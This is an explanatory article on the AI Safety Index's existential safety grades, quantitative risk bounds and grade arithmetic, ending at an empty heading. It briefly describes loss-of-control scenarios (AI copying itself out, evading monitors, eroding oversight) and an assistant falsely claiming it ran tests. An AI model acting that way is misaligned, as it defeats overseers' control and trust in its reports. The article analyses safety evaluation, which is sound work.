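# Quantitative safety guarantees in the AI Safety Index: how companies were graded on existential safety

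## The AI Safety Index and the idea of a quantitative safety bound

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has published four editions since late 2024. In each edition, a panel of outside experts gives every company letter grades from A to F in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how well a company has prepared for future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. In the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026), no area had lower grades. The evidence for this area includes a column showing whether a company has published numerical limits on the risk that its systems escape control.

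### The Institute and its report card

The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research, as founder and chair, and Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive. The institute also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, but its recent campaigns are mostly about AI and run under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". It therefore campaigns on AI policy as well as grading AI companies. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called for legally binding safety standards and argued that developers should build controllable tools instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Most of the companies it graded want to build AGI.

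The stated aims of the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), were to make companies more open, to encourage better safety practices and to help the public tell real safety measures from empty claims. That edition covered six companies and 42 indicators, an indicator being a single item of evidence such as a company's whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute dates it to November 2024, although press coverage began only on 12 December. Further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest covers nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) and spreads 37 indicators over six domains:

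- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities in its current models, and whether outsiders check them.
- Current harms (9): benchmark results, privacy, military use, and the record of serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4): the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it does on finding them.
- Existential safety (4): strategy, monitoring and research aimed at far more capable systems than today's.
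- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about models, incidents and lobbying. One indicator here is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, which is a policy position more than a safety practice.

Reviewers, not the staff of the Future of Life Institute, set the grades. The staff gather evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator. The Institute sent the July 2026 sheets to seven reviewers on 3 June. Reviewers graded the domains within their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the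 results. It keeps individual grades confidential.

Staff decide which questions go on the sheet and what counts as an answer, and reviewers decide how much each answer matters. An empty entry under "Quantitative Safety Plan" is therefore a staff finding, and readers cannot find out how heavily any particular reviewer weighed it.

The July 2026 panel had these members:

- David Krueger, University of Montreal
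- Sharon Li, University of Wisconsin–Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation
- Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley
- Robert Trager, University of Oxford
- Yi Zeng, Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell had also sat on the first panel in 2024; Trager was new. The Institute says it chose members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but they are not a random sample of the field. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that several of them share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the Index's approach penalises companies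 that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own controls.

### Existential safety and loss of control

AFP's report on the July 2026 edition of the index, published in Digital Journal as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), put "existential" in quotation marks. An existential risk is one that threatens the survival of humanity or would permanently ruin its prospects. The Future of Life Institute defines the existential safety domain as preparedness for "extreme risks from future AI systems that could match or exceed human capabilities". Chatbots that give bad medical advice or leak private data belong under current harms, so a company can score well on today's products and badly on existential safety.

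The most important route to catastrophe in this domain is loss of control, meaning any situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Companies and the Chinese government also use the concept. The grading sheet quotes a framework in which Anthropic describes models that "develop and pursue goals autonomously" in conflict with what developers intend or users want. Meta's framework lists possible forms of it, including a system that copies itself out of the company's computers, acquires resources on its own, or wears down people's ability to oversee it. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Institute's staff also cite, directly connects loss of control to threats to human survival.

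Two things have to go wrong. The system must try to do something its developers did not want, and the developers must fail to prevent it. Work on the first problem goes by the name of alignment: getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Work on the second is control, which means measures such as monitoring, restricted permissions and human approval that should limit the damage even when alignment has failed. For any given period, the arithmetic is

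P(loss of control) = P(serious misaligned action) × P(safeguards fail, given such an action).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of attempting something seriously harmful, and that the safeguards miss 1 in 1,000 such attempts. The yearly probability of losing control is then about 1 in 100,000. The miss rate is easy to get wrong because it has to describe how the safeguards perform against a system that is actively working around them. A monitor that catches 999 out of 1,000 clumsy errors might do far worse against a capable system that has worked out what it detects.

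Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI firms are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity, and that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks. It also concludes that developers must eventually face and reduce existential risk if they want to build generally intelligent systems. Its disagreement with those who would prioritize existential risk now is about timing, and much of it depends on how fast capabilities are growing.

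### A number, a failure and a list of assumptions

Engineers in other fields put numbers on failures all the time. Take the floor of an office building. A structural engineer might claim:

*The probability that this floor collapses is below one in a million per year, assuming that skilled crews built it under proper supervision, that the materials met their specification, and that the occupants maintain it and use it as an office.*

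That is a quantitative bound because it names a failure, limits its probability over a stated period, and lists the conditions under which the limit applies. The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, but the European design standard EN 1990 lists assumptions of this kind. If the tenant fills the floor with steel filing cabinets up to the ceiling, the bound is still correct for the conditions it listed, but it no longer applies to that floor, and someone has to redo the calculation.

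*Reliability Requirements*, a course text in structural engineering, describes risk as an attribute of the analysis, not of the physical structure, and says people should always communicate it as conditional on the assumptions behind it. Two competent engineers who make different assumptions can give different risk figures for the same floor, and both can be right.

A bound also differs from an estimate, because it claims that a probability is no higher than a certain level rather than giving a best guess. Tegmark has called on companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for "the probability that we will lose control" over superintelligence. The name refers to Arthur Compton, the physicist associated with calculations, made before the first atomic bomb test, of the chance that the bomb would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety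 calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own calculation put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%. That figure is a disputed estimate, not an upper bound.

A valid bound can also be alarming, as it would be if a company stated, with good evidence, that its chance of losing control was below 20% a year.

### Guarantees, thresholds and "low risk"

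A bound can rest on anything from a hunch to a careful analysis. A quantitative guarantee is a bound backed by a proof, or by an argument as strong as a proof, so it holds whenever its assumptions hold. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, by Skalse, Bengio and colleagues including Tegmark and Russell, proposes building AI systems that carry such guarantees. One ingredient is a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. If this model leaves out something in the real world, the system can still do harm even when the proof is correct.

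The Future of Life Institute uses "guarantee" more loosely. Its 2025 proposal uses "quantitative guarantees" to mean company assessments that bound the risk of major harm below a level set by national authorities. These assessments need not contain a proof, so they are bounds in the sense above. The Institute would require them for systems as strong as OpenAI's o3, which was new in early 2025. For AGI it would also require "formal guarantees", meaning mathematical proof that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. The numerical bounds that the Institute's staff look for on the grading sheet are therefore the weaker of the two requirements it wants the law to place on AGI developers.

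Companies mostly publish capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards, for instance when a model becomes able to give serious help with cyberattacks. Building codes use a similar rule when they require sprinklers above a certain height. But a building's height is not its probability of burning down, and a model's score on a hacking test, however precise, is not the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that probability from the score, someone would have to work out who has access to the model, how often they would try to misuse it (or how often it would act on its own), and how often the safeguards would fail.

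A risk threshold, by contrast, is the maximum probability or expected amount of harm that someone is prepared to accept. It sets the standard that a bound has to meet. Nuclear power is the usual example. In the 1990s, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had a goal of limiting the risk of core damage, an accident that harms the reactor's core, to one in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have about one such accident per century. In its 2025 proposal, the Institute says that American plants can operate only if experts approve a study putting the annual meltdown risk below one in a million. That is a hundred times stricter than the NRC goal (though a meltdown and core damage are not exactly the same event), and NRC policy at the time was that safety goals should not decide specific licensing cases. Other industries do have numerical limits on catastrophic accidents,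 but this one was looser and less binding than the Institute's summary suggests.

A developer that calls a risk "low" gives the public some information, but one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and probably only a disaster would show the rating to be wrong. A number at least lets outsiders compare the risk with a threshold, question the assumptions behind the estimate, and notice when it changes from one model to the next.

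An AI company could state a bound in the same form as the office floor's by claiming that the probability of its model taking a seriously harmful action against the company's intentions, and of the company failing to stop it, is below one in 10,000 per year of internal use. The claim would assume that the model runs only on monitored servers, that staff review every alarm, and that the model has no dangerous abilities beyond those found in testing. Such a bound would be hard to defend. Structural engineers can use measured material strengths and a long record of collapses, but there is no record of human-level AI systems escaping control from which to estimate a rate.

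In July 2026 the Institute's staff recorded the same finding for all nine companies: "No public-facing quantitative safety plan found." The best grade in the domain was a D+, and six companies failed. Companies racing each other may have skipped a calculation that other dangerous industries do routinely, in which case the missing number counts against them. It may also be that nobody yet knows how to do the calculation for these systems. The finding would then be the same for the most careful developer and the most reckless one, and would reflect the state of the science more than the conduct of any company. These explanations could both be partly true, because a company that cannot put a limit on a risk still has to decide whether to keep building the system that creates it.

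## What the existential safety domain asks companies to show

The evidence on existential safety fills eleven pages of the July 2026 edition. It covers four indicators: a company's strategy, its monitoring and control of the AI systems it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for safety research elsewhere. For each indicator, staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote a definition, explained why the indicator matters, and reported what they had found on each company. The last page has a five-step grading scale and empty boxes for the reviewers' grades.

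A company that wants a good grade on existential safety has to work mainly from what the Institute wrote, because there is little other guidance. The Institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address planning for existential risk, and its staff found no binding Chinese rules on the subject, only leaders' speeches and policy guidance. For the safety frameworks domain, by contrast, the staff could list matching provisions in the EU's code of practice for AI developers and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois.

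### The strategy indicator

The Institute starts from the companies' own ambitions. It says that they aim to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that many of them expect to succeed within two to five years. Its staff then look for a published strategy and consider how deep, specific and credible it is. They want three components:

- Technical alignment and control plan: a research agenda for solving the alignment and control problems, evidence that the company would detect a misaligned system and could reliably keep it from escaping human control, and a procedure for handling serious warning signs.
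- AGI planning: a plan for the period when AI matches or passes people in critical fields, including the conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing models. The company should also have a roadmap to cyber-defences that can withstand terrorists and well-resourced states, and should reach that level before critically dangerous systems exist.
- Post-AGI governance: an account of who would govern such systems or how society would control them, what would stop insiders from using them to seize political power, and how the company would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

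A company could put some of this in writing soon, because it requires decisions by management and no new scientific discoveries. Examples are the conditions for a halt and a rule that no single executive may direct the most powerful model alone. These steps may still be expensive or awkward.

The research agenda requirement is much harder to meet. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies should "ideally" have agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems", and to solve them "very soon". A drug company with an excellent research programme might still be unable to show, before any trials, that it is highly likely to cure Alzheimer's disease within a few years. The Institute's answer is that a strategy should become more sophisticated as a company's ambitions grow and its timelines shorten, because the failures could be irreversible and global.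 On this view, a company that forecasts AGI in three years has three years to solve the problem. It is reasonable to hold a company to that, although the grade then depends partly on how hard the problem turns out to be. The Institute doesn't specify a probability for "highly likely" or a date for "very soon", so one reviewer may take "highly likely" to mean 70% and another 99%.

In the December 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute said companies could either present a credible plan for controlling and aligning AGI or make clear that they do not intend to build it. The July 2026 grading scale has no separate grade for a company that takes the second option, and the definition is written as if none has.

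The staff gather evidence from official documents, research papers and blog posts, and note whether a company's leaders declared a strategy or members of its safety team only proposed it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), reviewers had objected that blog posts from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers could not represent the plans of the whole organisation. Safety frameworks get only a brief mention under strategy because they have their own domain.

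The staff also leave out documents that mainly advise other actors, such as governments. The 2024 edition had a similar rule. The exclusion makes sense, since an essay urging governments to slow AI development gives readers little information about what its author's company will do if they don't. In practice, it isn't applied strictly. The Institute's July 2026 summary of the domain lists OpenAI's call for new governance institutions among the "constructive attempts", alongside the companies' own work.

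### The quantitative safety plan column

The staff recorded their findings on strategy in a table with one row per company. One column describes the company's strategy, and the next is headed "Quantitative Safety Plan (Quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk)".

The column has no explanation beyond that heading because it is not one of the four indicators, each of which has a definition and a paragraph on why it matters. The word "quantitative" does not appear in any of the four definitions. A company that read the definitions but skipped the table could miss that the Future of Life Institute was looking for a number.

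The heading requires a company to limit a risk numerically, so a promise to keep the risk "low" is not enough. The number has to concern the failure of control or alignment, which excludes even a precise capability threshold. The company must also publish the number, since the staff's standard entry is that they found no "public-facing" plan. A risk estimate kept in internal files leaves the cell empty. The Institute concedes that its staff generally find it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy, because companies control what they disclose.

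Much else is unclear, including which failure the number should describe. The heading joins control and alignment with a slash, so with the invented figures from the previous section, a company could report the 1 in 100 yearly chance of a harmful attempt as its limit on alignment failure, the 1 in 1,000 miss rate as its limit on control failure, or their product, 1 in 100,000, as its limit on losing control altogether. All three would fit the heading, though the largest is a thousand times the smallest. It is also unclear how severe a failure must be to count. A coding assistant that falsely reports having run its tests has failed at alignment in a small way, and such failures may be common in a system that has almost no chance of escaping human control.

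The period a risk figure covers matters just as much. Suppose a company claimed that its chance of losing control was below 1 in 10,000. If that is a daily figure, and each day carries the same independent risk, the yearly limit is about 3.6%, or 1 in 28. Stating the same figure per year would make the claim nearly 365 times stronger. A company could also state the risk per task, per model or over the entire time it runs the system.

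A bound's strength also depends on how confident the company is in it. A company that is 99% sure the true risk lies below its number has a fairly strong bound. If it is only 50% sure, the number is a median estimate, and the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. The heading covers both cases. It also sets no maximum level of risk, so even an alarmingly high bound would presumably count as a quantitative safety plan.

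The heading also does not specify which systems the number must cover. The domain is about future AI, but a company can only test the models it has. A bound for this year's model might be sound and have little bearing on its successor. The Institute does not say who should check the calculation. The risk assessment domain includes an indicator for independent review of safety tests, but the column's heading does not require companies to have an outsider examine their bounds or to publish their working.

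Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, has been far more specific. On the web page for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute quoted him as wanting proof that companies can reduce "the annual risk of control loss to one in a hundred million". He said companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve those numbers.

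Russell also described his figure as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, although it is a hundred times stricter than the meltdown figure in the Institute's 2025 proposal and ten thousand times stricter than the American regulator's old core-damage goal. The figure is his own. It does not appear on the July 2026 sheet, and other reviewers had no instruction to use it.

The vagueness has not yet affected a result, because the staff found nothing they considered a quantitative plan from any company. It would matter if a company published something like "below 5% a year, by our own estimate". The staff would then have to decide whether an unchecked estimate counts, and reviewers would have to decide whether to reward the company for candour or mark it down for the 5%.

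### Monitoring, research and outside support

The second indicator, internal monitoring and control interventions, covers measures that would detect and prevent harm if an AI system used by a company's own staff were misaligned. The Future of Life Institute singles out internal use because it is usually the first time a highly capable system interacts with the outside world over longer periods, often before anyone outside the company has seen it.

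The reviewers want concrete plans that take effect at stated capability thresholds, published methods for testing the controls, and a procedure for investigating a system that may be deceiving its developers. General statements about monitoring are not enough, and research on monitoring counts only if the company says whether and how it will put it into practice.

This comes closer than anything else in the domain to the second half of the loss-of-control formula, the chance that safeguards fail when a system attempts something harmful. A measured failure rate for a company's safeguards would be very useful to anyone trying to calculate a bound. But the definition mentions methods for testing controls and not the results, so a company could apparently meet it without publishing a failure rate.

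For technical AI safety research, the staff count publications. Most of the count comes from a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about extreme risks. His collection runs to July 2025. The staff extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. A publication qualifies if it is plausibly helpful for averting large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Examples include work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check). Papers on improving capabilities or on hallucinations do not qualify, nor do the model cards that accompany releases.

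Publication totals since 2023 range from 46 for Anthropic and 40 for Google DeepMind to zero for four companies. These are the most precise figures in the domain, but they measure only how much a company publishes. A minor paper counts as much as a major advance, and a company could publish a great deal without getting closer to bounding its own risk. The count is still useful because a company that publishes nothing gives outsiders no research to check or build on.

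The last indicator, supporting external safety research, covers three kinds of help:

- mentoring, for instance through MATS, a training programme for people entering alignment research
- money, including grants and free or cheap use of the company's models
- deep access to models, such as versions without safety measures, early access to unreleased systems or permission to retrain them

Releasing models openly can help a company on this entry. The staff noted that when Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they in effect give outside researchers deep access. Mistral has complained that the Index penalises open release, but that complaint does not apply to this entry, whatever its merits elsewhere.

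### What the grades mean

Reviewers give the whole domain a single letter grade, with an optional plus or minus. The Institute supplies a grading scale to keep them consistent, and has substantially rewritten it since the first edition.

| Grade | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe from superintelligent AI | Comprehensive, well-evidenced strategy with "quantitative safeguards" and research plans |
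| B | Strategy very likely to prevent catastrophe | Strong strategy with clear aims and technical routes likely to prevent catastrophe |
| C | Strategy will probably prevent catastrophe | Basic strategy with few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Strategy might reduce some large risks | Weak strategy, vague or incomplete, with little technical rigour |
| F | No strategy, or a useless one | No credible strategy; safeguards missing, or the company adds to the risk |

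Neither version contains a figure. The July 2026 version uses the word "quantitative" only in its description of an A, and its description of a C refers to "measurable" safeguards. Even an A does not strictly require a bound on the risk of failure. A company that had measured how often its monitor catches staged misbehaviour would have a safeguard with a number attached, although it might have no idea how often real misbehaviour occurs. Reviewers may well have had bounds in mind, since they had just read a column about them.

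The grading scale's description of a B includes no numbers, so a company with a strong strategy, clear aims and a technical route likely to prevent catastrophe could earn one with an empty cell under "Quantitative Safety Plan". Taken literally, the scale means that a missing number can keep a company from an A but cannot by itself explain a D or an F. Reviewers who gave grades that low must have found the strategy weak in other ways or given the column more weight than the scale does, which they were free to do.

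The grading scale also focuses mostly on strategy. It mentions research in its descriptions of the A and C grades, but it doesn't mention support for outside researchers. A company that funds academics generously but has no plan of its own would earn little credit under this scale.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute graded companies on how likely their strategy was to work, from a guarantee at the top through "very likely", "probably" and "might" to useless at the bottom. A C meant that a company would probably prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI. By 2026 a C required only a basic strategy, a general focus on preparedness and research, and limited safeguards. Anthropic received a D+ in both editions, but because the criteria had changed, the matching grades are poor evidence that its preparedness stayed the same.

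### How the wording changed between editions

The first edition called this domain "Existential Safety Strategy". It had four indicators then too: control and alignment strategy, capability goals, safety research, and support for external safety research. Under capability goals, the staff recorded what powerful systems each company said it wanted to build. Under strategy, they summarised and quoted each company's documents, with no column for numbers. The top grade, however, required quantitative guarantees. In comments on Anthropic, one reviewer stressed the need to move toward "logical or quantitative guarantees of safety".

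In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute shortened the domain's name to "Existential Safety" and gave the indicators their present names. It dropped the indicator on capability goals and added one on internal monitoring and control. The change fits one of the Institute's criteria for choosing indicators in that edition, which was to favour measures that companies had demonstrably taken over commitments they had only stated. The companies' ambitions became the opening premise of the strategy indicator's definition.

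Another 2025 criterion was "high signal value", meaning that an indicator should reveal real differences between companies. The first edition had gone further and omitted precautions for which there was no conclusive evidence of a difference. A column with the same entry for all nine companies would therefore have been a poor candidate for an indicator, though it can still inform the absolute grades that reviewers are supposed to give.

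In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged every company to publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect" for controlling the AGI or superintelligence it plans to build, without mentioning numbers. The Institute used stronger language in its December 2025 key findings, writing that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai were speaking more openly about existential risk but had not yet backed this up with "quantitative safety plans", concrete ways to deal with alignment failures, or credible monitoring and control. The names of the four existential safety indicators did not change then or in July 2026, when the only two additions to the Index were in the current harms domain.

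The Institute therefore added the column after the December 2024 edition and no later than July 2026, and the phrase in the column's heading was in use by December 2025. The executive summaries of the two 2025 editions do not show whether the staff already had a separate column for it. Over the same period, the Institute dropped the word "guarantee" from the grading scale, and it now looks for "bounds" in the evidence and "safeguards" for the top grade. A bound is easier to supply than a guarantee, but a missing one is far more visible now that each company has a cell for it in the table.

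The July 2026 edition's executive summary gives each of the nine companies a short list of recommendations. None of these recommendations is to publish a bound on the risk of losing control. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's advice to Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds in its safety framework with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", but such thresholds would not in themselves put a limit on that risk.

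## How the grades are calculated and what companies received from 2024 to 2026

Staff at the Future of Life Institute calculate the AI Safety Index scores by converting reviewers' letter grades to numbers, averaging them across reviewers, and then averaging the results across domains. Readers can check most of this arithmetic, although the July 2026 edition contains fewer of the necessary figures than the first edition did.

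### From letters to numbers

The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point system, which assigns values to grades as follows: A+ (4.3), A (4.0), A- (3.7), B+ (3.3), B (3.0), B- (2.7), C+ (2.3), C (2.0), C- (1.7), D+ (1.3), D (1.0), D- (0.7) and F (0). The *FLI AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) used the same scale.

Most neighbouring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but D- and F are 0.7 apart, so a single F lowers an average considerably. If three reviewers give a company a D- and a fourth gives it an F, the average is 2.1 ÷ 4 = 0.525, which is too low for a D-, so the company gets an F.

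Not every reviewer grades every domain. For the first edition, the staff chose one subset of the seven panellists to grade existential safety and another to grade current harms. At least four people graded each domain, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute did not report how many of the seven reviewers graded existential safety in July 2026.

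The domain score is the plain average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. In the first edition, the staff published every domain score to two decimal places, so readers can check the overall scores. Anthropic scored 2.67 for risk assessment, 2.83 for current harms, 1.67 for safety frameworks, 1.57 for existential safety, 2.42 for governance and 1.63 for transparency. These average 2.13, the overall score the Future of Life Institute gave.

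The average of the domain scores also matches the printed overall score for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It differs slightly for the other two companies. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) has a printed overall score of 1.11 but a domain average of 1.125, and Meta has a printed score of 0.65 but an average of 0.667. These gaps are a little too large to come from rounding, but neither changes the company's letter grade.

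Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, one existential safety indicator would make up 1/24 of a company's overall score and one information sharing indicator 1/60. Reviewers choose their own weights, however, so the real shares may be quite different.

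In the first edition, the staff lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey. They also planned to give xAI and Zhipu AI a bonus of a third of a grade step for being smaller, and included this in the reviewers' grading sheet. They later dropped the bonus for simplicity, which the Future of Life Institute says did not affect the ranking.

### How an average becomes a letter

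A company receives the highest letter whose value its average score reaches, so averages are never rounded up to the next letter. The Institute calls these values "grade boundaries" and does not explain further, but the published scores make the rule clear.

In the first edition, for instance, OpenAI scored 1.68 for current harms, only 0.02 short of a C-, and received a D+. In July 2026 OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 became a C, although it is much closer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0). xAI's 0.65, which is close to a D- (0.7), became an F. Rounding down fits all 36 domain scores in the first edition and all 30 overall scores in the four editions.

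A tiny change in a score can change the letter grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C and gave it a downward arrow on the scorecard. Over the same period, its existential safety grade rose from a D to a D+.

A company gets an F in a domain when its average is below 0.7, even if some reviewers gave it a better grade. In 2024 three companies received an F for existential safety, with scores of 0 for Zhipu AI, 0.17 for Meta and 0.35 for xAI. Every reviewer must have given Zhipu AI an F, since any other grade would have raised its average above zero. Meta and xAI each got at least one better grade. If four reviewers graded the domain, one D- and three Fs would average 0.175, which fits Meta's score.

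The July 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, so an F there could stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral received five Fs and a D- for information sharing, and its overall score was 0.33. The staff calculate the overall score by adding the six domain averages and dividing by six. A D- average is below 1.0, so if every F had been zero, Mistral's overall score would have been below 0.17. One F average below 0.7 is too small to make up the difference, so at least two of the five were above zero, which means that some reviewers gave Mistral a passing grade in those domains. Existential safety may or may not have been one of them.

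### The existential safety grades in four editions

The Institute had not published a fifth edition by early October 2026. The grades for existential safety so far are:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
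| Z.ai (Zhipu AI until July 2025) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |
| Best grade | D+ | D | D | D+ |

A dash means the edition did not include the company. Of the 30 grades, 19 are Fs, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have received a higher grade.

OpenAI's grades have changed the most. Its average rose by more than 0.6 points, from below 0.7 in July 2025 to at least 1.3 a year later. Google DeepMind has stayed within a few tenths of a point of a D. The lowest-scoring companies can improve considerably and keep the same letter grade. Meta scored 0.17 in 2024, and its average could since have quadrupled, to 0.68, without changing its F grade.

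These grade changes are harder to interpret because the panel also changed. It had seven reviewers for the first edition, six in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026, and only four people served on all four panels. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio was on the first panel but none of the later ones. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the December 2025 edition, in which OpenAI rose from an F to a D.

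With so few reviewers, replacing one can change a company's grade. If four reviewers each give a company a D, the average is 1.0. If a reviewer who gives an F then replaces one of them, the average falls to 0.75 and the grade to a D-, even though the company has done nothing differently. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot distinguish this effect from a real change in a company's conduct.

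### Where the published figures disagree

The Future of Life Institute wrote of existential safety in the key findings of the July 2026 edition, both in the full report and on the web page, that "No company exceeds C-". This is literally true, but it suggests that at least one company received a C-, and the highest grade on the scorecard is a D+. The scorecard matches the separate table of grades for the domain, so the D+ is more likely to be right. The sentence may have survived from a draft, or someone may have been thinking of an individual reviewer's grade.

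The Future of Life Institute also gave OpenAI two overall grades in this edition, "C+, 2.28" in the results chapter and C in the scorecard on the same page. The rule about boundaries supports the C, and Axios also reported a C.

The letter grades alone don't support some of the claims about which company leads a domain. The Institute's staff wrote that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+. They also wrote that Anthropic leads the other five domains, including existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+. The staff must have been comparing averages that they did not print. On existential safety, both companies' averages lie between 1.3 and 1.7, so Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by less than 0.4 points.

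Descriptions of the scale vary. The Future of Life Institute's web pages for December 2025 and July 2026 list only whole letters, from A (4.0) to F (0). If these were the only boundaries, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a C and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 an F. However, the grades on the scorecards include pluses and minuses and match the finer scale.

Other errors don't affect any grade. The full July 2026 report introduces its list of nine companies as "the eight companies". On its July 2025 page, the Future of Life Institute states in one place that every domain has five indicators and in another that domains have between four and eight. Because of such errors, anyone quoting a grade should take it from the scorecard and check the letter against the score.

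### The July 2026 scores without existential safety

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all received their lowest grade for existential safety, so the domain pulls down their overall scores. To find out by how much, one can take it out and average the other five. If S is a company's overall score and E is its existential safety score, then

score without the domain = (6 × S − E) ÷ 5.

Multiplying by six gives the total of the six domain scores, subtracting E removes one of them, and dividing by five gives the average of the other five.

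Anthropic's total is 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. The Institute has not published E, but a D+ means that it is at least 1.3 and below 1.7. The midpoint, 1.5, gives (15.96 − 1.5) ÷ 5 = 2.89. If E were 1.3, the result would be 2.93, and if it were almost 1.7, 2.85. The published 2.66 is rounded and could be anything from 2.655 to 2.665, which could move the result by up to about 0.006 either way. Anthropic's score without existential safety is therefore between 2.85 and 2.94, which is a B- in every case.

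The same calculation for all nine companies gives these results:

| Company | Published overall score | Score without existential safety | Grade without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.85 to 2.94 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.39 to 2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.15 to 2.22 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.44 to 1.59 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.91 to 1.06 | D- or D |
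| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.90 to 1.05 | D- or D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.63 to 0.79 | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.42 to 0.57 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.25 to 0.40 | F |

The ranges are wider for the companies with an F, because an F covers every average from 0 to 0.7.

Anthropic and OpenAI each move up one grade step. Anthropic was only 0.04 points short of the next boundary and OpenAI only 0.02, so the letter change makes the effect look bigger than it is. Anthropic gains roughly 0.2 points, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind gain slightly less.

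The top four stay in the same order because their ranges do not overlap. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose published scores differ by 0.01, could swap places. The bottom three also stay in the same order, and possibly none of them would gain, since their other grades are nearly as bad.

The uncertainty over the C- does not change the letter grades Anthropic and OpenAI would get without the existential safety domain. If the sentence about a C- were right and Anthropic's existential safety score were between 1.7 and 2.0, its score without that domain would be between 2.79 and 2.86, which is still a B-. OpenAI would still get a C+ on the same assumption.

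The 2024 domain scores are public, so that year's grades without existential safety can be calculated exactly rather than as ranges. Meta would have risen from an F to a D- (0.77) and Zhipu AI from a D to a D+ (1.35). The other four companies would have kept the same letter grades, and the ranking of all six would not have changed. Anthropic's score would have risen from 2.13 to 2.24, which is still a C.

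A reader who thinks the existential safety grades are worthless can therefore ignore them and still get nearly the same ranking. Most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral comes from the other domains. But the leading companies would look somewhat better, and the reader would miss that the Institute's reviewers think even those companies are badly prepared for more powerful systems.

### How much the missing plan cost

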